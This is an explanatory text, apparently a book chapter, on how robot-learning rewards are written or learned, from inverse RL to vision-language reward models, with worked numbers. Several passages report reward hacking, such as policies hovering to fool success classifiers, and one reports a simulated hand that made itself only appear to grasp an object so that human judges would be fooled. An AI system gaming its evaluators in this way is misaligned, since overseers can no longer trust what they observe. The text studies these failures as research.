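Sometimes the measurements a reward formula needs aren't available in the new setting. The stacking reward uses the positions of both bricks, which the simulator provides, but Popov and colleagues note that a real setup would need extra instruments to determine them. If the designer uses a camera estimate instead, errors in the estimate change the reward. With an error of up to 1 cm, a brick 2 cm above the table can pass the 3 cm height check.

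In other cases all the measurements are available, but the weights no longer suit the task. In the memory-module reward, pressing a half-inserted module with 30 N scores 2.50 per step, compared with 1.90 for hovering. If a tighter connector requires 90 N, the larger force penalty reduces the score for pressing to 1.90, so the policy gains nothing by starting to push. The formula still describes the task reasonably well, but the force weight has to be lower.

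One participant's reward in the Hungry Thirsty study fails in the same way. It gives 1.0 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of them, and −0.05 for being both. An agent that stays at the water earns up to 0.5 per step. By a rough calculation that ignores discounting, an agent that goes back and forth between food and water earns about 0.6 per step when they are 3 steps apart. When they are 9 steps apart, it earns only about 0.4 because it has less time to eat. The reward is therefore valid only in the first layout. Of all the rewards participants submitted, 83% were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners and 47% when they were in opposite corners.

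A formula can also omit something that never varied during training. Suppose the memory-module reward has no term for touching cables, because no training board had a cable near the slot. On a board with a cable across the direct path, the arm pushes straight through it. Testing on the training boards could not have revealed the omission, because a reward with a cable penalty would have produced the same behaviour there.

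### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose a method for this last problem. It treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, and only for the setting the designer had in mind. The method assumes that the total reward of an attempt $\xi$ is a weighted sum $w^\top\phi(\xi)$, where $\phi(\xi)$ lists measured features, such as the distance travelled or the number of contacts with a cable. Let $\tilde w$ be the written weights, $w^*$ the intended ones and $\tilde M$ the training setting. Then

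$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\!\Big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \,\big|\, \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\big]\Big)$$

Under this model, designers are more likely to write a reward if optimising it in the training setting leads to behaviour that scores well on the intended reward. A higher $\beta$ means assuming that the designer is better at writing such rewards. Applying Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible set of intended weights, given the reward the designer wrote.

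In the cable example, no training attempt involves contact with a cable, so the expected score is the same whatever weight the designer intended to give cables. The written reward therefore provides no evidence about that weight. The designer may have left cables out because they seemed harmless or because the designer never thought of them, and the method allows for both possibilities.

To plan cautiously, the robot then draws several sets of weights from this distribution and scores each step of a possible path with whichever set gives the lowest value. If the sampled weights for touching a cable are −10, 0 and 10, the robot scores contact as −10, so the arm goes around the cable.

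Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps contained dirt, grass and a target, while the test maps also contained 5% lava, which the written reward didn't account for. Robots that optimised the written reward as given entered the lava more often than robots that used inverse reward design. This was also true when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements for each cell.

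All methods did considerably worse when a terrain classifier processed the measurements first. The classifier could label cells only as dirt, grass or target, so there was a good chance it would label at least one lava cell as the target.

Cautious planning also makes the robot avoid anything unfamiliar, including harmless or useful things. An arm using this method might not work on a motherboard of a new colour. The experiments are also far from real manipulation. They use small grids and rewards that are weighted sums of features, and the method has to solve a planning problem for every candidate reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxes one restriction by allowing any form of true reward for which the Bayesian calculation is feasible.

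### What a written reward makes easier

Hand-written rewards are easier to fix than learned ones because people can read the terms, find the faulty one and change it. Krakovna and colleagues list conditions that would rule out the flipped brick. The red brick's top face must be above its bottom face, and its bottom face must line up with the top of the blue brick. Fixing a learned reward usually takes new training data, and learned rewards have transfer problems of their own.

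A designer can also test a written reward before training. Knox and colleagues' checks for order and risk require only a few imagined attempts and some arithmetic. Ten minutes of this would expose the hovering problem in the memory-module reward. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) lists interpretability among the desirable properties of a reward, along with preserving the best policy and giving informative feedback.

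The studies of driving papers and of Hungry Thirsty both recommend keeping two separate rewards. One measures task success and stays fixed, while the other guides learning and may change with the algorithm. Someone who changes the robot or the discount factor then knows which terms to retune and can compare policies using the fixed reward. Behboudian and colleagues gradually reduce the guidance to zero during training, so that even misleading guidance doesn't affect the final policy. They demonstrated this on simple simulated problems.

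A designer can read a reward and still miss a mistake in it, as the 53% of invalid rewards in Hungry Thirsty show. Each repair can also require another measurement. The conditions for the flipped brick depend on its orientation as well as its height, which makes the reward harder to use on a real arm. A reward that passes a test with one algorithm may still fail with a stronger one because, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, a very good algorithm may find a way to exploit a small error that a weaker one would have missed.

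## How did robots come to learn rewards from examples?

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives peg insertion from camera images as an example of a simple task whose reward is hard to write. A person who can't write a good reward for seating a memory module can usually still seat one by hand, or tell by looking whether one is seated correctly. Methods for learning rewards use such demonstrations and judgments as training data. These methods developed over about two decades, and most of them fixed a specific fault in an earlier one.

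### Working backwards from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to find a policy for a given reward, while **inverse reinforcement learning** tries to find a reward that would explain a set of demonstrations, which are recordings of someone doing the task well. Ng and Russell (2000) set out three algorithms for this in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to recover the reward, not just copy the behaviour, because they considered the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". For example, a copied movement fails when the motherboard is 1 cm further away, but a reward for seating the module still applies.

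The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains their central result. Suppose the demonstrator's choice in every state is the action $a_1$. Let $R$ list the reward of each state, and let $P_a$ be the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another after action $a$. Let $V$ list the discounted return from each state if the demonstrator carries on as before, which works out as $V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$. The demonstrated behaviour is optimal exactly when, in every state and for every other action $a$,

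$$P_{a_1} V \ge P_a V$$

The left side is the average return from the states that the demonstrated action leads to, and the right side is the same average for the other action.

Any constant reward, such as zero everywhere, meets this condition, because every policy then earns the same return and the demonstrated one ties for best. Less trivial rewards that also meet it cause more trouble in practice. If the module and the tool reach full depth together in every demonstration, a reward for the tool's depth fits the recordings as well as a reward for the module's depth. But only the reward for the module's depth is still correct when the module slips in the gripper.

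Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. Among the candidates, they looked for the reward that made the demonstrated action better than the next best one by the widest margin, and they added a penalty that kept the reward at zero in most states. These preferences exclude the all-zero reward and favor a simple one, but the demonstrations don't guarantee that it is the true reward.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't identify the reward, so more demonstrations of the same kind don't resolve the ambiguity. For agents whose choices include some randomness, they show that demonstrations of the same task under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve it. The ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same policy where the robot will work, but it matters once somebody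 uses the reward in a new setting or the policy reaches states that no demonstrator visited.

### Allowing for imperfect demonstrations

Human demonstrations vary and contain mistakes, so often no meaningful reward makes all of them optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed instead that people usually, but not always, choose well. In their model, the probability of a path $\zeta$ is

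$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\, e^{\theta^\top f_\zeta}$$

Here $f_\zeta$ contains the totals of measured features along the path, such as the number of hard contacts, and $\theta$ contains their weights, so $\theta^\top f_\zeta$ is the path's total reward. The term $Z(\theta)$ is the sum of the same exponential over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. If there are only three ways to seat the module, with total rewards of 2, 2 and 1, their probabilities are 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. The model allows clumsy demonstrations but gives them a low probability.

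Many probability distributions over paths have the same average features as the demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preference among paths beyond matching those averages. The formula follows from this choice, which is why the method is called maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the recorded paths as probable as possible. Each adjustment moves $\theta$ in the direction given by the average features of the demonstrations minus the average features of the paths the model predicts. If demonstrations contain one hard contact on average and the model's paths contain three, the weight on hard contacts goes down. The all-zero reward is no longer a solution in general, because it makes every path equally likely, including those that knock the module against the board.

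Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on taxi routes, using more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 drivers in Pittsburgh. They trained the model on a fifth of the trips. Its most likely route matched at least 90% of the driver's route on 53% of the remaining trips, compared with 43% for the fastest route.

### From road maps to robot arms

The taxi model relied on a complete road map to compute $Z$, and on 22 features that people had chosen. A robot arm pressing a part into a slot has no such map, because nobody can list all its possible movements or predict the exact result of each contact.

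Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, replaced the weighted features with a neural network $c_\theta$, which assigns each attempt a cost, or negative reward. They estimated $Z$ from the robot's own attempts. With $N$ demonstrations and $M$ sampled attempts $\tau$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in \text{demo}} c_\theta(\tau_i) + \log \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j \in \text{samples}} \frac{\exp(-c_\theta(\tau_j))}{q(\tau_j)}$$

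The first term lowers the cost of the demonstrations, and the second raises the cost of the robot's own attempts, especially those whose current cost is low. Dividing by $q(\tau_j)$, the probability that the robot would make that attempt, corrects for the robot making some attempts more often than others.

After each update, the robot improves its policy against the new cost and collects more attempts. The samples therefore move towards states to which the network currently assigns a low cost. Errors in the cost do the most harm in these states, and random movements rarely reach them. Several later methods kept alternating between improving the policy and correcting the reward.

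The team tested it on a PR2, a research robot with two arms, after guiding an arm by hand through 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task. In one task, the robot had to place a plate gently in a slot of a dish rack. The new method succeeded every time, while an earlier method that used a fixed set of samples never did. A cost function the team wrote by hand had made the robot move so aggressively that it cracked a plate.

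In the second task, pouring almonds into a cup, policies trained together with the cost function succeeded 84.7% of the time with the cup in new positions. When the team reused the learned cost function to train new policies for those positions, success fell to 34%. Finn and colleagues concluded that on complex tasks the learned cost functions tend to explain the demonstrations only locally, and they suggested keeping the policy and discarding the cost function. That is a sensible way to get a working robot, but it gives up the transferable definition of the task that Ng and Russell wanted. The team also tried to learn cost functions directly from camera pixels and failed, because too many different functions fitted the data.

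### Can a learned reward transfer?

One reason for poor transfer is reward shaping. Adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to a reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so optimal demonstrations look the same with or without it. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how this hidden shaping goes wrong. A learned reward that depends on both state and action can take the form

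$$\hat r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(T(s,a)) - \Phi(s)$$

where $T(s,a)$ is the state that action $a$ led to during training. If the same action leads somewhere else in a new setting, the extra terms no longer describe what happened. Suppose a bracket always stood to the left of the slot, so that every demonstration went round it on the right. The learned reward may pay the arm for moving right at that point. On a board with the bracket on the right, the arm earns the same reward for running into it.

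Their method, AIRL, trains two networks against each other. A discriminator $D$ estimates whether a step came from a demonstration or from the policy, and the policy learns to make that distinction difficult. AIRL gives the discriminator a particular form:

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\exp f(s,a,s') + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s)$$

The policy receives the reward $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f - \log \pi(a \mid s)$. The function $h$ accounts for the shaping, and $g$, which depends only on the state, is the reward kept for later use. Fu and colleagues proved that $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward also depends only on the state, each action has a predictable result, and the states are sufficiently connected.

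In one test, AIRL learned a reward from a simulated four-legged robot running forwards. The researchers then disabled and shrank two of the robot's legs. A new policy trained on the learned reward turned the robot to face forwards and crawled with the hind legs, scoring 130.3. The policy trained by imitation on the intact robot failed to move forwards and scored −58.8. Training on the true reward gave 315.5, so the learned reward transferred to the altered robot, but with a considerably lower score than the true reward.

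A reward that depends only on the state cannot include some useful terms, such as a penalty for commanding a sudden push. In *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) let the reward depend on actions too, but first compress states and actions into a representation that carries as little information as possible about how the environment responds. On four simulated tasks with changed dynamics, their rewards agreed better with the true reward than those of earlier adversarial methods.

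AIRL's guarantee applies to changes in the effects of actions. A new camera angle or a motherboard of a different colour changes the reward function's input, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

### Asking which attempt was better

Demonstrations require someone who can do the task with the robot's body, usually by moving the arm by hand or steering it remotely. Judging an attempt is often easier, so in **preference-based reward learning** a person watches two short clips and picks the better one. The best-known early example with neural networks is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017).

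The usual model gives each clip a predicted total reward and turns the difference into a probability. For clips $A$ and $B$,

$$\hat P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp \sum_{t \in A} \hat r(s_t,a_t)}{\exp \sum_{t \in A} \hat r(s_t,a_t) + \exp \sum_{t \in B} \hat r(s_t,a_t)}$$

This is the formula of Ziebart and colleagues with only two possible paths. The loss for fitting the reward network is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(A,B,\mu)} \Big[\mu \log \hat P(A \succ B) + (1-\mu)\log \hat P(B \succ A)\Big]$$

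where $\mu$ is 1 if the person preferred $A$, 0 if the person preferred $B$, and 0.5 for a tie. Suppose the network predicts totals of 2.5 for $A$ and 1.9 for $B$, which gives $A$ a 65% chance of being preferred. The loss is 0.44 if the person does prefer $A$ and 1.04 if not, so a wrong prediction causes a larger correction.

The answer applies to the whole clip, so if $A$ is better because the arm backed off and realigned before pushing, the network has to learn from many other comparisons which moment made the difference.

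This method was slow to spread to real arms because it took so much human and robot time. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) points out that Christiano and colleagues needed about a thousand comparisons and tens of millions of steps, even in simulation and without camera images. That many steps would keep a real arm busy for weeks. The paper adds that comparisons are hard to make early in training, when every attempt may be equally bad.

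### Success classifiers and how policies fooled them

A photograph of the finished task is easier to provide than a demonstration or a thousand comparisons. A success classifier learns from such images to estimate the probability $p(\text{success} \mid s)$, and the reward is its logarithm:

$$r(s) = \log p(\text{success} \mid s)$$

A state with a 1% probability of success gets a reward of −4.6, one with 50% gets −0.7, and one with 99% gets −0.01. If the probability rises gradually as the arm approaches its goal, the classifier provides a dense reward without anyone having to write one by hand.

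The classifier also needs examples of failure, and these caused problems in early versions. Suppose all the failure images show the module well away from the slot. The network can then classify its training data perfectly just by detecting whether the gripper is near the slot. A policy trained on this reward learns to hover near the slot instead of inserting the module.

Training pushes a policy towards states whose reward is too high, so the policy finds classifier errors that a person testing random images might never come across. The policy can also reach states unlike any training image, where the classifier's output may be almost anything. According to Singh and colleagues, fully preventing this would require failure examples that cover the whole range of possible states, which nobody can collect in advance.

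### VICE: using the policy's own states as failures

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, let the policy supply the failure examples. Their method, VICE, starts with a set of successful states and repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits.
2. Train the classifier to separate the successful examples from the visited states, treating every visited state as a failure.
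3. Improve the policy using the updated classifier as the reward.

If the policy reaches a state that the classifier mistakes for a success, it returns there often. The state then appears many times among the failure examples, so its reward drops and the policy has to try other states.

This also labels real successes as failures once the policy starts to succeed. An ordinary classifier's output would drift towards 0.5 for a seated module that appeared equally often in both sets. VICE uses AIRL's discriminator, which accounts for the policy's action probabilities separately, so in theory $f$ still converges to the log-probability of success.

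Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a plain classifier whose failure examples came from a random policy. In one simulated task, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a goal 3 m away. It finished an average of 2.71 m from the goal with the plain classifier and 0.64 m with VICE. In another, an arm pushed a cylinder towards a target using camera images, and the final distance was 0.25 with the plain classifier and 0.09 with VICE. VICE also did better on average than a sparse reward based on the true position, which gave 1.61 m for crawling and 0.17 for pushing, probably because the log-probability guides the policy before its first success. The crawling results varied a lot across the five runs, so VICE's lead over the true reward is less certain there than its lead over the plain classifier.

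They also dealt with a mismatch in the reward itself. Adding up $\log p$ over an attempt gives the log-probability that the task is complete at *every* step, which suits balancing better than inserting. Their alternative computes the probability that success happens at least once:

$$Q(s,a) = \log\Big(p(s,a) + \big(1 - p(s,a)\big)\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{V(s')}\big]\Big)$$

Here $Q$ is the log-probability of success from now on, given action $a$, and $V$ is the same quantity for the next state. In a task where an arm throws a block at a target, the block's closest distance to the target fell from 0.36 to 0.25.

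However, this formula overestimates success for near misses because it treats each step as an independent chance to succeed. If the classifier gives a module stuck 1 mm short a 10% probability of success, holding it there for 30 steps raises the overall probability to 96%, even though the module hasn't moved.

VICE needed a lot of data. It used 10,000 examples of success for the cylinder task, and its training algorithm discarded old experience after each update, so training required far more practice than a real arm could reasonably provide.

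### Asking a person about the most suspicious states

Singh and colleagues adapted the idea to real robots by having a person label a small number of states during training. At regular intervals, the program shows the person the state with the highest predicted probability of success among those reached since the last label, and the person marks it as a success or failure. The program then adds the label to the training data and updates the classifier.

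A common rule in machine learning is to request labels for the examples with the most uncertain predictions. Singh and colleagues found that this worked less well because they wanted to stop the policy from collecting false rewards, which come from states that the classifier confidently mistakes for successes. A wrongly rejected state does less harm, since the policy has no incentive to seek it out.

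The full method, VICE-RAQ, combines these questions with VICE. When the answer is "yes", it adds the state to its success examples. It does nothing after a "no", because VICE already treats the state as a failure. The method also reuses stored experience, which reduces the practice needed to a few hours.

Neural networks often switch abruptly from "failure" to "success", so the reward gives little guidance in between. To make the reward change more gradually, the team also blended pairs of training images and their labels. For example, a mixture of 70% success image and 30% failure image gets the label 0.7. Blending helped on two of the three simulated tasks and slightly hurt results on the third.

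On a real arm, the policies received only camera images of 84 by 84 pixels. Each task started with 80 images of successful outcomes. The table gives success rates over ten trials, where "questions only" means active questions without VICE.

| Task | Training time | Questions | VICE-RAQ | Questions only | VICE only | Plain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 90 minutes | 25 | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
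| Drape a cloth over a box | 4 hours | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Put a book into a shelf | 3 hours | 75 | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

People labelled less than half a percent of the states in each run. The plain classifier failed completely on all three tasks, which is strong evidence that exploitation was the main obstacle. The perfect scores are imprecise estimates, because a policy that succeeds only three times in four would have about a 6% chance of ten successes in ten trials. None of the tasks required millimetre precision. In the simulated version of the mug task, anything within 3 cm of the goal counted as a success.

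### Packaged methods and the return of the written reward

By 2024, these methods were available in ready-made software. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) released a package for training real robot arms that let users choose between a hand-written reward, a success classifier and VICE. Its policies for inserting a circuit board, routing a cable and moving objects between bins each took 25 to 50 minutes to train on average, and they always or almost always succeeded.

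For the circuit board, the most precise of these tasks, the team used a hand-designed reward. It checked only the gripper's position, so a policy could not exploit the errors of an image classifier, but it relied on the gripper holding the board rigidly. The same group's later system, HIL-SERL, used an image classifier for the memory module.

### Learning a dense reward for insertion

A classifier gives useful guidance only if its output happens to rise before the task is complete. A progress model is trained to produce this rise. In the simplest version, each frame in a recording of a successful attempt is labeled by its position in time, so a frame at time $t$ in a recording of length $T$ gets the progress value $t/T$. This method needs no manual labeling and avoids training a policy against a discriminator, which is often unstable.

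By 2020, roboticists had applied progress estimation to precise contact tasks. They trained models on both images and touch readings to obtain dense rewards for inserting a peg into a hole and a plug into a USB socket. Touch readings help because a plug pressing on the rim of a socket can look the same to a camera as a plug entering it, but the two produce different forces.

Time is an imperfect measure of progress. If a demonstration lasts six seconds and the module covers its last millimetre in 0.3 seconds, the progress value differs by only 0.05 between a module one millimetre short and a seated one. A model with an error of 0.1 can't reliably detect that difference. Time labels also rise during a pause, and a module that has just jammed gets a higher value than it had a moment earlier, when it was still free.

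*DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) instead learns a dense reward from sparse signals that mark the stages of a task, plus demonstrations if available. On three families of simulated manipulation tasks with more than 1,000 variants, the researchers could reuse the learned rewards on variants left out of reward training. Large pretrained reward models later extended this reuse to tasks described in words.

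### What the examples leave out

Pictures of success don't show how the robot achieved it. A module inserted with 40 N of force looks the same once seated as one inserted with 90 N, so a classifier trained on the pictures gives both the same reward, even if the 90 N insertion cracked a solder joint.

Comparisons rank attempts but don't show which ones succeeded. If every clip in the data shows a failed insertion, the network can rank all of them correctly and still have no basis for judging a fully inserted module. It gives its highest reward to the best failure or to some outcome that isn't in the data.

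All human labels depend on what the person can see. In one case, people judged a simulated hand from video, and it learned to position itself so that it only appeared to grasp the object. More labels from the same camera view would not have corrected this.

Successful demonstrations contain no failures. In a good recording, the module passes through the half-inserted position on its way down, so a model trained only on such recordings learns to treat that position as part of an attempt that is going well. A module jammed at the same depth produces nearly the same image and gets nearly the same reward. Because the demonstrator never jammed the module, backed off or stopped a millimetre short, the data contain no examples that would teach the model to score those states lower. Adversarial methods such as VICE fill some of this gap with the policy's own mistakes, but only after the policy has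 made them, and they label states by where they came from rather than by whether the task succeeded. HIL-SERL addresses the gap by having operators collect failures deliberately.

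## How do general vision-language reward models work?

A success classifier judges only one task, so a different connector needs a new classifier and new labelled examples. In HIL-SERL, operators typically collected about 1,200 examples for each task. A vision-language reward model instead takes a written instruction, such as "press the memory module into its slot", along with images or video of an attempt, and returns a reward. In principle, the same model can judge a different task when given a new instruction.

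Developers build these reward models from vision-language models, which are neural networks trained on large collections of internet images and text. Such a network can already recognize a drawer and interpret the instruction "open the drawer", but its rewards are unreliable without further training. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models on scoring robot videos and found none that did well across all robots and scenes. Developers therefore train the network further on robot videos with reward labels.

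Some reward models score the finished attempt, and others estimate progress at each moment. Progress estimates can provide a dense reward, but they have to be accurate at many more moments and require more computation. *Robo-Dopamine* notes that slow reward calculations can delay training, and Nie and colleagues calculate the rewards for their insertion tasks while the arm resets between attempts.

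Both kinds of model need examples of failure, which are scarce because most large robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations. Real failures are also harder to label. A recording of a success ends at full progress by definition, but it isn't obvious how much progress to assign when a module jams, comes halfway out and jams again.

### A score for the finished attempt

RoboReward watches a video of the whole attempt and scores the final state from 1 to 5:

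| Score | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change relevant to the goal |
| 2 | A small change towards the goal, but not enough |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet |
| 4 | Correct except for one minor requirement |
| 5 | All requirements met |

Lee and colleagues chose this scale after an experiment on three tasks in Robomimic, a robot simulator. They trained versions of a vision-language model to predict success or failure, continuous progress, or progress in five levels, then trained policies with each version. Both kinds of progress reward worked nearly as well as the simulator's true success signal, while the learned success-or-failure reward did much worse. The true signal was also binary, so the model's errors caused the poor performance, not the lack of intermediate rewards. Errors on the binary label probably did more harm because mistaking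 failure for success gives full reward instead of none, while an error of one level changes the reward by only a quarter of the scale.

The training videos came from Open X-Embodiment and RoboArena. Open X-Embodiment contains about a million demonstrations on 22 kinds of robot, and every demonstration used from it received a score of 5. RoboArena contains real attempts by robot policies, including many failures, with progress scores from human evaluators.

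The team made further failures out of the successful videos in two ways:

- **Relabelling** keeps the video and changes the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf" and a complete failure for "clean the pot on the stove".
- **Clipping** keeps the instruction and cuts the video off early, so the task is still unfinished when it ends.

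Language models wrote the alternative instructions, and a vision-language model rejected examples whose score didn't fit the video. The resulting training set had 45,072 examples. In tests with the smaller of two RoboReward models, including both kinds of artificial failure in the training set reduced the average error from 1.450 to 0.845. Leaving out only the clipped videos gave an average error of 1.075.

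These techniques can't show every kind of failure, though. A relabelled video of a memory module being installed still shows the module seated correctly, and a clipped video shows it on its way in, so neither shows a module jammed at an angle.

### What an error of 0.665 means

The larger RoboReward model, with 8 billion parameters, had the lowest error of the 22 models on the team's benchmark of 2,831 human-checked examples. Its mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and the correct score, was 0.665. GPT-5 mini came second with 0.691. The model RoboReward was built from had an error of 0.892 before the extra training, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained specifically for robotics, had 0.906. These general models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

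An error of 0.665 is large for precise tasks, because a module that is almost fully seated should probably get a 4 under the rubric, only one level below success. In the average, scoring a 4 as a 5 also counts the same as scoring a 2 as a 3, although only the first mistake gives a failed attempt the full reward. Accuracy also varied between robots, with an error of 1.394 on videos of one two-armed robot.

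Lee and colleagues tested whether more accurate reward models produce better policies. They took reward models from different stages of training, plus the untrained original, and used each to train policies in Robomimic. More accurate models led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83, which supports using a benchmark to choose between reward models. But the experiment used ordinary simulated tasks and versions of one model, so it doesn't show how well a benchmark score predicts results on a precise insertion.

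The team then trained policies on a real WidowX arm using DSRL. This method starts with a pretrained policy that turns random noise into movements, and learns which noise to give it without changing the policy. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Human judging success | 75% | 90% |
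| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward clearly improved on the starting policy. Each result comes from only 20 trials, so the gap between RoboReward and human rewards on either task could be due to chance. Neither task requires millimetre precision.

### Elapsed time as a progress label

The easiest way to label training data for a progress estimate is to use the fraction of a successful recording that has elapsed at each frame. These labels always increase, so a model trained only on them has no examples of progress stopping or reversing. It may therefore predict rising progress even when the arm pauses, drops an object or jams it.

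Value-order correlation, a common measure of quality, doesn't reveal this problem. It compares a model's estimates with the order of the frames in a successful video, and a perfect score is 1. A program that only counted frames would score 1. To be useful as a reward, a model also has to give failed attempts lower values than successful ones.

### Learning from comparisons between attempts

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) keeps time labels for successful demonstrations and adds comparisons between attempts, so a failed attempt doesn't need a progress value. If a module jammed, came loose and jammed again, it is hard to say whether the attempt reached a progress of 0.4 or 0.7, but easy to say that an attempt that seated the module went better.

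Their dataset contains over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, as well as videos of people and simulated and failed attempts. The model, with 4 billion parameters, samples eight frames from a video and is trained on the sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{progress}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{success}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}}$$

For the progress loss, the model assigns probabilities to ten progress values between 0 and 1, and its estimate is the average of those values weighted by probability. The success loss trains a separate output to recognise when the task is completed. For the preference loss, the model takes two videos and predicts which one better follows the instruction.

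The training program creates these pairs without asking people for new judgments. It can pair a successful attempt with a failed one at the same task, or pair videos of two different tasks and give the instruction for only one of them. It can also play part of a successful video backwards, so that a module going into its slot appears to come out. The reversed frames get falling progress labels, and a video of the wrong task is labeled as zero progress throughout. Real failures that have no progress score are used only in comparisons.

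In the preference method of Christiano and colleagues, every comparison directly corrects the predicted rewards. Robometer has separate outputs for comparisons and progress, so a comparison with an unscored failure can improve the progress estimates only through the parts of the network that both outputs share.

Liang and colleagues tested the effect on 976 videos from scenes the model hadn't seen. "Ranking" in the table is Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the model puts failed, partly successful and successful attempts in the right order and about 0 when the order is random.

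| Training | Value-order correlation | Ranking | Gap between successes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, no real failures | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and real failures | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The value-order correlation hardly changes, while the ranking score doubles. The model trained only on progress labels put frames of successful videos in almost perfect order, but its final estimate averaged only 0.08 higher for successful attempts than for failed ones. The full model's gap was 0.32, which is still modest on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the test included failures that were not near misses.

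On a real arm, the team again used DSRL with Robometer's rewards to improve π0, a general pretrained policy. Success rose from 20% to 85% on a single-stage task in at most 45 minutes, and from 20% to 70% on a two-stage task. The team also used the model to determine when an attempt had succeeded and when to move to the second stage, so people only had to reset the scene.

With the smaller RoboReward model in the same role, the success rates were 55% and 20%. Liang and colleagues attribute these results mainly to the model giving top scores to the wrong behaviour, such as picking up the wrong object. Such a score ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

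Robometer relies on images, so it can't directly detect contact forces or an insecure grip. Its developers acknowledge that it may miss the resulting failures until they become visible.

### Measuring progress in hops

*Robo-Dopamine* changes both the progress scale and what the model predicts. Its reward is designed for precise tasks, where the decisive part may take only a moment.

To build the scale, annotators mark the frame where each subtask of a demonstration ends, and each subtask gets an equal share of the progress. Suppose a demonstration consists of four seconds of approach, 1.5 seconds of alignment and half a second of pressing the module in. Pressing would account for about 8% of the progress with labels based on elapsed time, but a third with equal shares for the three subtasks.

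The model then compares two moments, a "before" and an "after", and predicts how far the robot has moved between them. With $\Phi$ for progress, the training target is called a hop:

$$\mathcal{H}(s_p, s_q) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\Phi(s_q) - \Phi(s_p)}{1 - \Phi(s_p)} & \text{if the robot moved forward} \\[2ex] \dfrac{\Phi(s_q) - \Phi(s_p)}{\Phi(s_p)} & \text{if it moved backward} \end{cases}$$

A forward hop is the share of the remaining work that the robot completed, and a backward hop is the share of earlier progress that it lost. Moving from 0.8 to 0.9 progress is a hop of 0.5, because it covers half of what was left, while moving from 0.1 to 0.2 is a hop of only 0.11. If the robot backs off a jammed module and progress falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the hop is −0.44.

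Hops have two advantages over plain differences. Hops between −1 and 1 always keep the estimate between 0 and 1, while adding up plain differences can push it above 1. Hops also give large labels to small movements near the end of the task. For example, completing the last 2% is a hop of 1, the largest possible value. However, the model can predict this hop correctly only if the two images differ visibly.

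The developers trained models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on 35 million examples from about 3,400 hours of robot, simulation and human video. Training the larger model took about two weeks on 128 graphics processors. It can use several cameras at once, which helps when the gripper blocks a view. In a test on 180 recordings of stacking, folding and clearing a desk, it correctly classified 92.8% of recordings using several cameras and 83.9% using one, labeling each a success, partial success or failure.

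### Three estimates and a consistency check

If the system added up predicted hops from the start of an attempt, small errors would accumulate. It therefore averages three estimates of the current progress:

- the previous estimate plus the latest hop, which is sensitive to small changes but drifts,
- the hop from the starting image to the current one, which doesn't drift,
- 1 plus the (negative) hop from an image of the finished task back to the current one, which is most sensitive near the end.

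Suppose the previous estimate was 0.80 and the latest hop is 0.5, which gives a new estimate of 0.90. If the comparison with the start gives 0.85 and the comparison with the finished task gives 0.80, the combined estimate is 0.85.

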